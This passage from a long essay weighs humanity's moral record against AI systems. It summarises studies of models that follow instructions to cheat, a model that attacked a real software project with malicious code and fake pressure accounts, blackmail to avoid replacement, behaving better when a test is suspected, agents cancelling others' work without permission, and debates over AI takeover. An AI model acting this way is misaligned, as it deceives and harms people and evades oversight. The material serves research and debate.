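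The other argument does not depend on history. Suppose someone is 95% sure that prisons are not a moral catastrophe, and equally sure about abortion, neglect of the global poor, and 12 other independent issues. The chance that she is right about all 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so she should think it more likely than not that she is wrong about at least one.

The answer depends heavily on assuming that the errors are independent. If no two of the 15 errors could occur together, the chance of at least one would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. Williams points out that some do exclude each other, since a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if all the errors came from a single flaw in how people reason about morality, either all of them would occur or none would, and the chance would be only 5%. The true figure is probably between the two. The 5% for each issue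 is also only an illustration, and it seems much too low for farmed animals.

In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher thinks the weaker premise of the inductive argument is that the present resembles the past. Democracies have a free press and let most adults vote, so victims can complain more effectively than a Roman slave could. But this doesn't protect animals, foreigners or people not yet born, so any great wrong that persists in a democracy is likely to have victims like these.

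Past societies were not independent cases, because many inherited slavery from their neighbours or ancestors. This weakens the induction less than one might expect. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, if something has happened in all *n* independent cases so far, the chance that it will happen in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even if history amounts to only ten independent societies, the chance is 11/12, or about 92%.

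A deeper difficulty is that people judge the past by present values, so every generation would find its ancestors immoral even if values drifted at random. Romans, in turn, would probably condemn modern people for neglecting the gods. *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress* (Stokes, 2017) describes the opposite worry, that past errors threaten confidence in current beliefs. Williams assumes that moral facts exist, but readers who reject that assumption can still accept a weaker version of his conclusion, that their descendants will probably condemn something they now consider normal.

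History gives stronger evidence that societies commit great wrongs than that they fail to notice them. Roman lawyers held that slavery was contrary to natural law. Many of the policemen at Józefów were sickened by the killing but carried on. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes three philosophers who write that past generations committed "tremendous moral wrongs on the basis of false moral views", though they add that the self-interest of the powerful also played a part. Where people already suspect that something is wrong, as with factory farming, better moral knowledge may not change much.

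Williams recommends that societies invest in moral inquiry and stay flexible enough to correct their mistakes quickly. Danaher replies that a society that can change quickly can also change for the worse, and that rigid constitutions exist partly to prevent this. The American constitution has both delayed moral improvement and protected it. It originally barred Congress from banning slave imports before 1808. Since 1865 it has prohibited slavery, except as a punishment for crime, and that ban is hard to reverse because the constitution is hard to amend.

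## How AI systems behave in comparable situations

Researchers have given language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of the tests that economists and psychologists designed for people. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developer then trains it further to be helpful and avoid harm. Newer models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, so researchers can study what they do as well as what they say.

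### Dividing money

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play the dictator game and several other games, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. The chatbots were more generous than most people. Their choices were consistent with giving equal weight to their own winnings and their partner's.

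But a chatbot has nothing to spend $100 on, so it isn't clear that it loses anything by giving away money in a game. These results are closer to the survey in which people divided an imaginary $1,000 between two others than to the experiments with real cash.

Generosity also depended on the type of model. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado gave OpenAI's models 100 points each to keep or put into a shared pot, as in the social dilemmas that researchers give students. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which reasons step by step before answering, contributed 20% of the time. One plausible reason is that developers train such models on problems with a correct answer, and the textbook answer to this game is to keep the points. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and step-by-step reasoning is now standard, so neither figure describes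 a current system.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models as agents for participants who could earn more if the agent misreported a die roll. Most human agents did not carry out an instruction to cheat as much as possible, but the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually did. The most effective safeguard tested was an explicit ban on misreporting in the task's instructions. Models that gave generously in one game could therefore be less honest than people in another.

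### Choosing between lives

Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave four models and a representative sample of Americans the same moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models were more altruistic than the Americans when individual sacrifices would benefit a group. But they favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would do more good. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse depending on whether a user asked about doing something or about refraining from it. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

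*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) inferred models' values from thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Few people would openly state such a ratio, and a chatbot asked directly whether lives have equal value will normally say yes. One weakness of the method is that it forces a choice between outcomes a model might otherwise treat as equal, so a slight bias in ambiguous cases can produce an extreme ratio.

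### Farmed animals

Models' answers about animals resemble those of the people who wrote their training data. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė et al., 2025) tested this, partly with about 1,000 statements that treated animals as less important because of their species. The models usually recognised these statements as discriminatory but seldom condemned them. On a standard questionnaire, they expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people do, but they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals.

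When asked for longer pieces of writing, the models often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. This resembles the meat paradox in people, though appetite can't be the cause. The models probably learned it from a culture that treats pigs as food and dogs as pets. Some of their answers also suggested that they gave more weight to mental capacity than to species. When a human and an animal had equal capacities, the models showed no preference for the human.

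These tests measure the opinions models state and the text they write. They don't show what an agent would do if it ran a farm or ordered food for a school, where a preference for the cheapest eggs could affect thousands of hens. The safest conclusion is that models have inherited much of the human moral circle, including people's low regard for the animals they eat.

### An attack on a real software project

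In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers left internet access on and disabled the filters that normally block hacking so they could measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were by Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that carried out 43 runs in total (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

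In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete within the set limits, but the model also broke those limits in runs where it had everything it needed.

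In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario with a simulated internet. Just before the attack, they added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

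When the researchers also added a section telling the AI not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. A direct ban worked much better than facts about the victim, as it had in the die-rolling experiment.

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between words and conduct. Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. How often models attacked depended on the set-up. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

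### How this compares with human inconsistency

The closest human parallel to Mythos 5's behaviour is the experiment in which people who expected to eat meat within minutes lowered their opinion of the animal's mind. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated character, which would have made the attack harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that he was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the assigned task.

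Many other attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in only 11 to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. The runs without it are probably better compared to a shopper buying the cheapest eggs without thinking about hens than to one inventing an excuse.

The gap between stated values and behavior differs in two ways between people and AI models. A person who buys cage-free eggs pays more for them, while a model that abandons an attack gives up only success at its task. The model's answer about the attack and the attack itself also came from separate runs, so the model did not usually condemn the attack and then carry it out in the same run. Voters who ban cages and then buy caged eggs are the same people and remember doing both.

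Haslam and Reicher think Milgram's volunteers continued because they were committed to the experiment, and Mythos 5's behaviour also resembles this account. But Milgram's experimenter kept urging the volunteers on, whereas nobody was urging Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer.

### The same test with eight models

To measure how common this behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

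| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

A low attack rate does not always indicate restraint. When Opus 5 did not attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles instead, so they might have attacked more often if it had been easier.

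Some models suspected that the situation wasn't real, which further complicates the comparison. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do to real people. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, so their low rates could mean either that they behave better or that they are better at spotting a test. Mythos 5, by contrast, raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs.

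### Teams that leave the problem to someone else

Human bystanders help less when others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in five Claude models. They asked either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic.

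The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep average costs to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Reaching the 95% target required treating at least 27 patients, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445.

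Teams favoured the budget more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 to 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A second task was to build a news recommender, which involved a choice between popularity and accuracy. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. So a model's behaviour in one team was a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

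Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, the gap averaged about 24 points but shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The link was much weaker on the news task.

The model that read the transcripts had access to each program's results, which could have made it more likely to find neglect behind bad ones, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. Each programmer had also received a separate part of the job, so they were more like officials in a large organisation, each responsible for one department, than strangers who happen to hear a scream.

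Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With people, too, it often helps to make one person responsible.

### Shared budgets and full calendars

In a 2024 study called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. A group that caught too many fish each month would soon have none. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs.

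Newer work uses more realistic tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of agents that each served a different person but drew on the same resource with a single agent that served everyone. In one task, agents working for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. In a third, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic and rebook the patients they displaced. The table shows the share of the best possible result for the first two tasks and the success rate for the third.

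| Task | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software fixes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software fixes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models were too ready to act, cancelling or shrinking others' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. These takeovers usually coincided with better results for the group, so an agent that respected others' claims could leave the group worse off.

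Some failures had little to do with selfishness. In a fourth task, agents placed group orders in which one person had a special request, sometimes for a medical reason. Teams honoured the request about half as often as a single agent did, partly because an agent often placed the order before reading the message. When agents could not order until they had read their messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when they simply tried again. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

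Paliskara and colleagues did not test groups of people, who might also have done badly. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares people with AI agents in a game where players choose between roads and lose time in traffic. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding the road that had been less crowded, even though they were stuck in long queues on the other one. The study attributes this to the agents running on the same model and so reacting in the same way. This is a failure of coordination rather than kindness, but it affects how to read every percentage above. If 10% of people would refuse an order, some particular people are likely to refuse, whereas all copies of a model that refuses 10% of the time share the same disposition and may all fail in the same situation.

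### Tests that models can recognise

The employees who received lost wallets did not know they were in an experiment. Language models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and this can change their behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7% when it stated that it was a test. The model chose what to write in each run, so this comparison doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the restraint, but it is a good reason to distrust low rates of harmful behaviour in such tests.

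Developers also train models to give considerate answers, so kind words are weak evidence of how a model will act. The training data includes published accounts of classic experiments such as dictator games and Milgram's shocks, and a model that shares money may be reproducing descriptions of fair behaviour. Unfamiliar tasks with real tools partly avoid this problem, which makes the hospital program and the hacking exercise more informative than another dictator game.

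Even good evidence about a model goes out of date quickly. A historian can use the policemen of 1942 to learn about people today because human nature has changed little. But Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of the simulated exercises and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 32% over three versions. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting the behavior of much more powerful systems, especially if they can do things that practical obstacles prevented their predecessors from doing.

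## Whether the record is a reason to trust human values over those of other agents

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its makers or users want. People often assume that such a system would also be benevolent. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, argues that human conduct gives little reason to expect this. Together with a final step from his later posts, his argument runs:

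1. People spend nearly all their money on themselves and those close to them. He cites a household budget in which gifts and charity came to 3.1%.
2. When selfish and altruistic wants conflict, the selfish ones usually win. Many people dislike animal suffering but still eat meat.
3. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, and wealth has not made them saints.
4. Aligned AI would mainly make people much richer again.
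5. People would therefore use it mostly for their own consumption.
6. By an impartial standard, a want doesn't count for more because a human has it.

He concludes that it is unclear whether a future under human control would be better, impartially, than one under AIs with other goals.

Barnett doesn't think selfishness is always bad, because if everyone is rich, it makes little difference whether people spend their money on themselves or on each other. He worries about beings who have no money, such as farmed animals and perhaps future AIs. He also doubts that benevolent AI would sell, because an employer wants a worker who works for him rather than for all sentient life. An aligned AI might obey the law, but that wouldn't rule out factory farming, which is legal.

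The first three premises match the record fairly well, though Britain's long campaign against the slave trade is an exception to the second. The fifth is less certain, since it assumes that people with vastly more wealth would divide it much as they do now. Even if they did, the conclusion would depend on how much good the small share spent altruistically could do.

### Better by what standard?

A total utilitarian judges a future by the sum of wellbeing in it. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he opened in 2020, Barnett points out that this view has no built-in preference for humans. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to enjoy the future, but AIs that replaced humanity might be conscious, content and very numerous.

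A person-affecting view, in the form Barnett discusses, gives most weight to people who are alive now. On that view, a takeover that killed them would be a disaster however happy the AIs were, while even stingy owners of aligned AI might do them a lot of good. Rich countries gave 0.33% of their national income in aid in 2024. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and its owners gave away the same share, their gifts would be worth more than three times what the world produces today. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks even AIs that took over might leave humans a tiny share of resources, which could support a very large population, but he also thinks billions of people could die in the takeover.

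Other people are loyal to the human species as such. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a blog post by Scott Alexander, imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than humans, and have hopes of their own, but Alexander expects nearly everyone to want to fight them off. He doubts that this is prejudice, since nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property explain the reaction better than loyalty to the species does. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not take over by force.

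Barnett asks why anyone who favours a group should favour the species rather than the people now alive, or just themselves. This is a fair challenge to species loyalty, but evidence about altruism can't settle it. Someone loyal to humanity doesn't need humans to be generous, just as a mother doesn't need her child to be kinder than other children to put that child first. The record of human conduct matters most to people who try to be impartial.

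### How much good a small share can do

Greenblatt replied to Barnett that selfish spending matters less than it seems. He expects nearly all future value to come from people who are trying to create it, and very little from the by-products of ordinary consumption.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people spend 2% of all resources altruistically, and that each unit spent this way does 1,000 times as much good as a unit of ordinary consumption. Out of every 100 units, the altruistic 2 produce 2,000 units of good and the other 98 produce 98. The altruistic 2% therefore yields 2,000 / 2,098, or about 95% of the good. In general, if the altruistic share is *s* and each altruistic unit does *k* times as much good, its part of the total is

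*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

Nobody has measured *k*. Greenblatt thinks it is large because computers built to run good lives could produce far more value than computers built to make products, even if the second kind were conscious. He adds that two groups could both want to create good experiences but disagree about which are best, so one group's efforts might be worth a hundredth as much by the other's standards. That would cut *k* from 1,000 to 10, and the altruists' part of the total from 95% to 17%.

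The 2% is also a high estimate. Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity, but only about 5% of that goes to international causes. If only those gifts counted as impartial, the altruistic share would be 0.1%. That share would produce half of the good if it were worth 1,000 times as much per dollar as other spending.

Barnett's main objection is that selfish consumption can do harm. A society that spends 90% of its wealth selfishly and 10% altruistically may build factory farms with the 90% and use a little of the 10% to improve conditions in them. To include this, suppose each ordinary unit still does 1 unit of good for the consumer but also does *h* units of harm to others. With the original figures, the total for every 100 units of resources is 2,000 + 98(1 − *h*):

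| Harm per unit of ordinary consumption | Total good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,098 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,118 |
| 21.4 | About 0 |
| 50 | −2,802 |

The future becomes worse than nothing once ordinary consumption does more than about 21 times as much harm as good. Meat may exceed this ratio, since a chicken may suffer for weeks to provide a meal that lasts half an hour. But meat is only a small part of what people buy, so the average over all consumption is much lower. If the altruistic share is 0.1%, though, the threshold falls to about twice as much harm as good.

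Greenblatt expects such harms to shrink because he thinks that, with mature technology, the cheapest way to make meat would very likely involve no animal suffering. He also expects selfish humans and selfish AIs to run similar economies, with similar side effects. If he is right, the harms would make both futures worse by a similar amount, and a human future with a few altruists would still be better than an AI future with none. Barnett's case therefore depends on AIs also having altruistic goals, or doing less harm than people. He thinks they may well have such goals, since few humans are utilitarians and AIs would only have to match them.

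### Would richer people want less for themselves?

In the forum discussion of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), one commenter says it is more or less a myth that abundance will satisfy everyone's selfish wants and leave only altruistic ones. The commenter argues that people keep raising their idea of what they need, since nobody two hundred years ago would have called air conditioning a necessity. The commenter also suggests that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before but always adds something.

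A logarithm alone doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on how people feel about giving. Suppose a woman spends *c* dollars on herself and gives away *g*. If every dollar she gives is worth the same to her, *a*, she maximises

ln(*c*) + *ag*

She stops spending on herself when her last dollar of consumption is worth no more to her than a dollar given away, which happens when *c* = 1/*a*. If that point is $1 million a year, she gives away everything above it, and at $1 billion a year she gives away 99.9%. But if the satisfaction of giving fades in the same way as the satisfaction of spending, she maximises

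ln(*c*) + *b* ln(*g*)

and gives away the fraction *b* / (1 + *b*) at every level of wealth. With *b* at 0.02, she gives just under 2% whether she is a nurse or a billionaire.

The evidence fits the second formula much better, since most Americans give a fairly constant share across a wide range of incomes. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that billionaires give only a slightly larger share of their wealth than the middle class. It adds that people could develop new selfish wants that grow almost as fast as their resources, such as collecting galaxies as a hobby.

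Greenblatt argues that altruists could end up with most of the computing power even if selfish wants never run out, because much of what rich people compete for is scarce by nature, such as land on Earth or the best-looking stars. Suppose 90% of people, weighted by wealth, mainly want status, and the other 10% want to use computers to create good lives. The 90% might spend their fortunes bidding against each other for the same few estates, while the 10% buy most of the computing power cheaply. This is a more plausible route to a good future than satiation, but it fails if vast amounts of computing power become a status symbol, as yachts are now, though Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

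### Would people improve?

People might also think harder about morality once they had time, education and very capable AI advisers. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most of them would reach the same correct view and act on it.

One reason is that most of what people now agree on, such as health and wealth, is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support a vaccination programme. If they had the technology to design whole lives, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss and the second for something quite different. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people setting out on a walk in slightly different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

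Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church ended plural marriage in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Past moral progress also depended heavily on mistreated people organising, striking and protesting, which animals such as chickens can't do.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which would help where cruelty rests on false beliefs, such as the belief that Jews threatened Germany. It would help less with people who already know the facts and would rather not act on them. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about reflection and trade led him to raise his estimate to around 10%, and he later settled on 5 to 10%.

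Barnett says he would regard human values as special if he expected them to improve greatly with wealth and technology. But he points out that AIs might also reflect on their values. Anyone who trusts human values because humans can reflect on them has to show that humans are more likely than AIs to reflect, and to reflect well.

### From unreliable humans to other agents

In February 2024 Ben Millwood, another forum user, argued in Barnett's thread that people are at least conscious and have moral values with the potential to be good, whereas nobody yet knows whether the same is true of AIs. Barnett called this an asymmetry, because AIs seem to have the same potential. He cited household spending, genocide, war, slavery and factory farming as evidence of what humans are like. Millwood replied that he expected factory farming to end, and that he expected a typical unaligned AI to seize power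 for a purpose people would find trivial.

Barnett is right to compare AIs with actual people instead of ideal ones. But while bad human conduct is a reason to trust people less, it doesn't show how AIs would behave, just as one surgeon's record of losing one patient in 20 doesn't show how well a surgeon who has never operated would do.

To argue that AIs would be no worse than humans, Barnett needs evidence about AIs, and he offers two considerations. AIs learn from human writing, so they probably share many human moral concepts. Companies also select AIs for being helpful and kind to users, whereas evolution selected humans for reproducing. Both are reasons for some optimism, but Mythos 5's attacks on a software project show that an agent can understand a moral concept without acting on it.

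It is just as hard to infer from a shared origin that someone can be trusted. In the Rwandan genocide, many killers were their victims' neighbours. Because there are centuries of evidence about people, knowing that someone is human gives a fair idea of what he might do, but that includes both hiding a family and betraying one.

Barnett suspects that many people prefer human control because they are partial to their own species. He asked his Twitter followers whether they would let three groups immigrate through a portal from another universe: humans much like us, humanlike people who care only about their families, and humanlike people who care only about maximising paperclips. Early results showed much more support for the first group.

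Greenblatt thought this was a poor test and proposed a different comparison:

- humans very similar to us
- humans with an inborn, unshakeable drive to maximise the number of paperclips, who care about other things only as a means to that
- aliens unlike us in almost every way, who nevertheless have something like morality, pleasure, pain and altruism, and take them about as seriously as we do

He would be almost equally happy with the first and third societies and quite unhappy with the second. He would prefer the aliens if they were considerably more altruistic than humans, so he isn't simply loyal to his species. Barnett replied that expecting humans or other evolved beings to be unusually thoughtful, without good evidence, is itself a bias, much like proposing to align AI with one's own friends because they seem especially wise.

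Greenblatt has shown that someone can prefer human control for reasons unrelated to species, but not that AIs would resemble the paperclip society more than the alien one. He expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own views than AIs would, because current training may give AIs complicated and oddly specific goals. This prediction is about how AI training works, so we can't use the history of human altruism to confirm or refute it.

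### Which AIs would make good successors?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. Many humans might fail this demanding standard.

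In a passage quoted in Barnett's thread, Christiano distinguishes between an AI that wants good things and an AI that matters morally, for example because it can suffer. An AI could have either property without the other. A conscious AI that loved making paperclips might matter morally and still fill the galaxy with something worthless, while an unconscious AI might create billions of happy people. Christiano thinks the AI's wants matter more in the long run, since they determine what it does with everything else. Barnett gives more weight to the AI's own satisfaction. He notes that under preference utilitarianism, which holds that getting what one wants is good in itself, AIs might not need to be conscious for their wants to count.

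Christiano also rejected the idea that people should welcome whatever their AI "descendants" choose to do. He thought comparing AIs to corporations was just as accurate as comparing them to children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%, which leaves the question largely open.

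### A human or an AI in sole control

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world for itself would be less bad than a person using AI to take it over.

He first compares how humans and AIs get their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and much of ordinary life still does, since nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI constantly and train it to be honest and kind. They sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, but they are trying to reward only good behaviour, and no such effort guided evolution.

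That comparison is between a typical human and a typical AI, and neither takes over the world. If one does, that is evidence that its character is worse than typical. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of AIs would rule badly and that these are 20 times as likely as the rest to seize power. Then 200 / (200 + 90), or 69%, of AIs that seize power would rule badly. If 30% of people would rule badly and these are 5 times as likely as the rest to seize power, the figure for people who seize power is 150 / (150 + 70), or 68%. The AIs' 20-point advantage over people therefore disappears among those that seize power.

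Davidson thinks these figures understate how strongly a takeover suggests that the human behind it is bad, because people who seize absolute power are especially likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. If bad people were also 20 times as likely to seize power, 90% of human rulers would be bad. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. But a dictator with nothing left to fear would have less reason to hurt anyone.

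An AI takeover would mainly show that training had failed to make the AI obedient and cooperative. Developers might still have succeeded in giving it decent goals, so Davidson treats a takeover as only moderate evidence that its goals are bad. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer stupid mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

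Commenters in the forum discussion objected that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, often produces goals that its trainers did not intend and that people might find hard even to recognise. They argued that an AI with such goals might wipe out humanity, while almost no competent human wants to. One commenter replied that Hitler needed other people to keep him in power, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if machines could have replaced them. Another thought that even a terrible human regime would be better than extinction, because the survivors might one day escape it.

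Davidson himself warned that future systems would spend much more of their training on automated tasks, which could teach them to finish the job above all else. Mythos 5's behaviour looks a lot like that. Davidson's description of current AIs as "really nice and ethical" was more persuasive in January 2025 than it is now. He also presented the comparison as a rough note.

His question is also narrower than Barnett's. Few ordinary people could or would seize the world, so household budgets are poor evidence about those who would. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with humans, because that would usually be more practical than overthrowing governments. An AI that worked within the law would not have given the same evidence of bad character as one that seized the world.

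### Minds that cannot complain

The record is most worrying where people have power over beings who can't resist. Digital minds (AIs or simulated people that can feel) could be in that position. Forethought points out that developers might design them to work without complaint, or even to enjoy servitude. Digital workers would then never start a movement to demand their freedom.

Barnett thinks it at least somewhat likely that the ability to suffer would make AIs more productive or cheaper to train. If so, buyers would face much the same choice as they do with eggs, and most shoppers have so far bought the cheaper ones. There could also be far more victims, because a company can copy software much faster than a farmer can raise hens.

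Even careful developers could mistreat AIs that deserve moral consideration. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them without creating dangerous AIs. Confining an AI, rewriting its goals or switching it off may be a sensible precaution, but doing the same to an innocent person would be a grave wrong. Developers could reduce this conflict by not building AIs that might deserve moral consideration, but they would need a way to tell which ones do.

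Unaligned AIs could also be unsafe guardians of other minds, since an AI that was indifferent to suffering might create suffering workers for the same reason a company would. But Barnett's case against assuming that human control is benign is strongest here, because people have treated animals this way for decades while agreeing that animals feel pain.

### Dividing power

If neither humans nor AIs are reliable, it may be better not to give any one agent all the power. Suppose 10% of people would use power altruistically and the rest selfishly. If one person, picked at random, ruled the world, there would be a 10% chance that an altruist controlled everything. If everyone had an equal share of power, altruists would control 10% for certain. Altruists' expected share is the same in both cases, but people with separate shares can also make deals. Real rulers are also not picked at random, and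 those who fight their way to absolute power are probably worse than average.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical legislature debating whether a company may use robots that suffer. After a long fight, the two sides agree that the company may use them only if it can show an ethics committee a clear need, which greatly reduces the suffering. The terms of such a deal depend roughly on each side's chance of winning outright, so even a minority can get some of what it wants.

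Agreements can also pay for moral public goods. In an example from Forethought, each person values their own private project a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. But people can vote such agreements down, as the Swiss did with a proposed ban on factory farming.

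Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if very good futures are hard to reach, the most likely route to one is trade between people with different values. But they warn that threats could undo the gains from trade. Someone who cares deeply about digital suffering is easy to blackmail, because an enemy can threaten to create more of it.

Dividing power also does little good if the people who refuse are easy to replace, as they were at Józefów. Giving a thousand copies of one AI model a vote each would add little protection, since they might all make the same mistake.

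A division may not last, either. In one scenario Greenblatt describes, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property, and end up owning nearly everything because they are better workers. Barnett would welcome AIs into the legal system, but a society that did so would need to decide early what AIs could own and how many votes their copies could cast.

Those decisions would probably reflect the interests of whoever already had power, as in 1833, when Parliament compensated slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.
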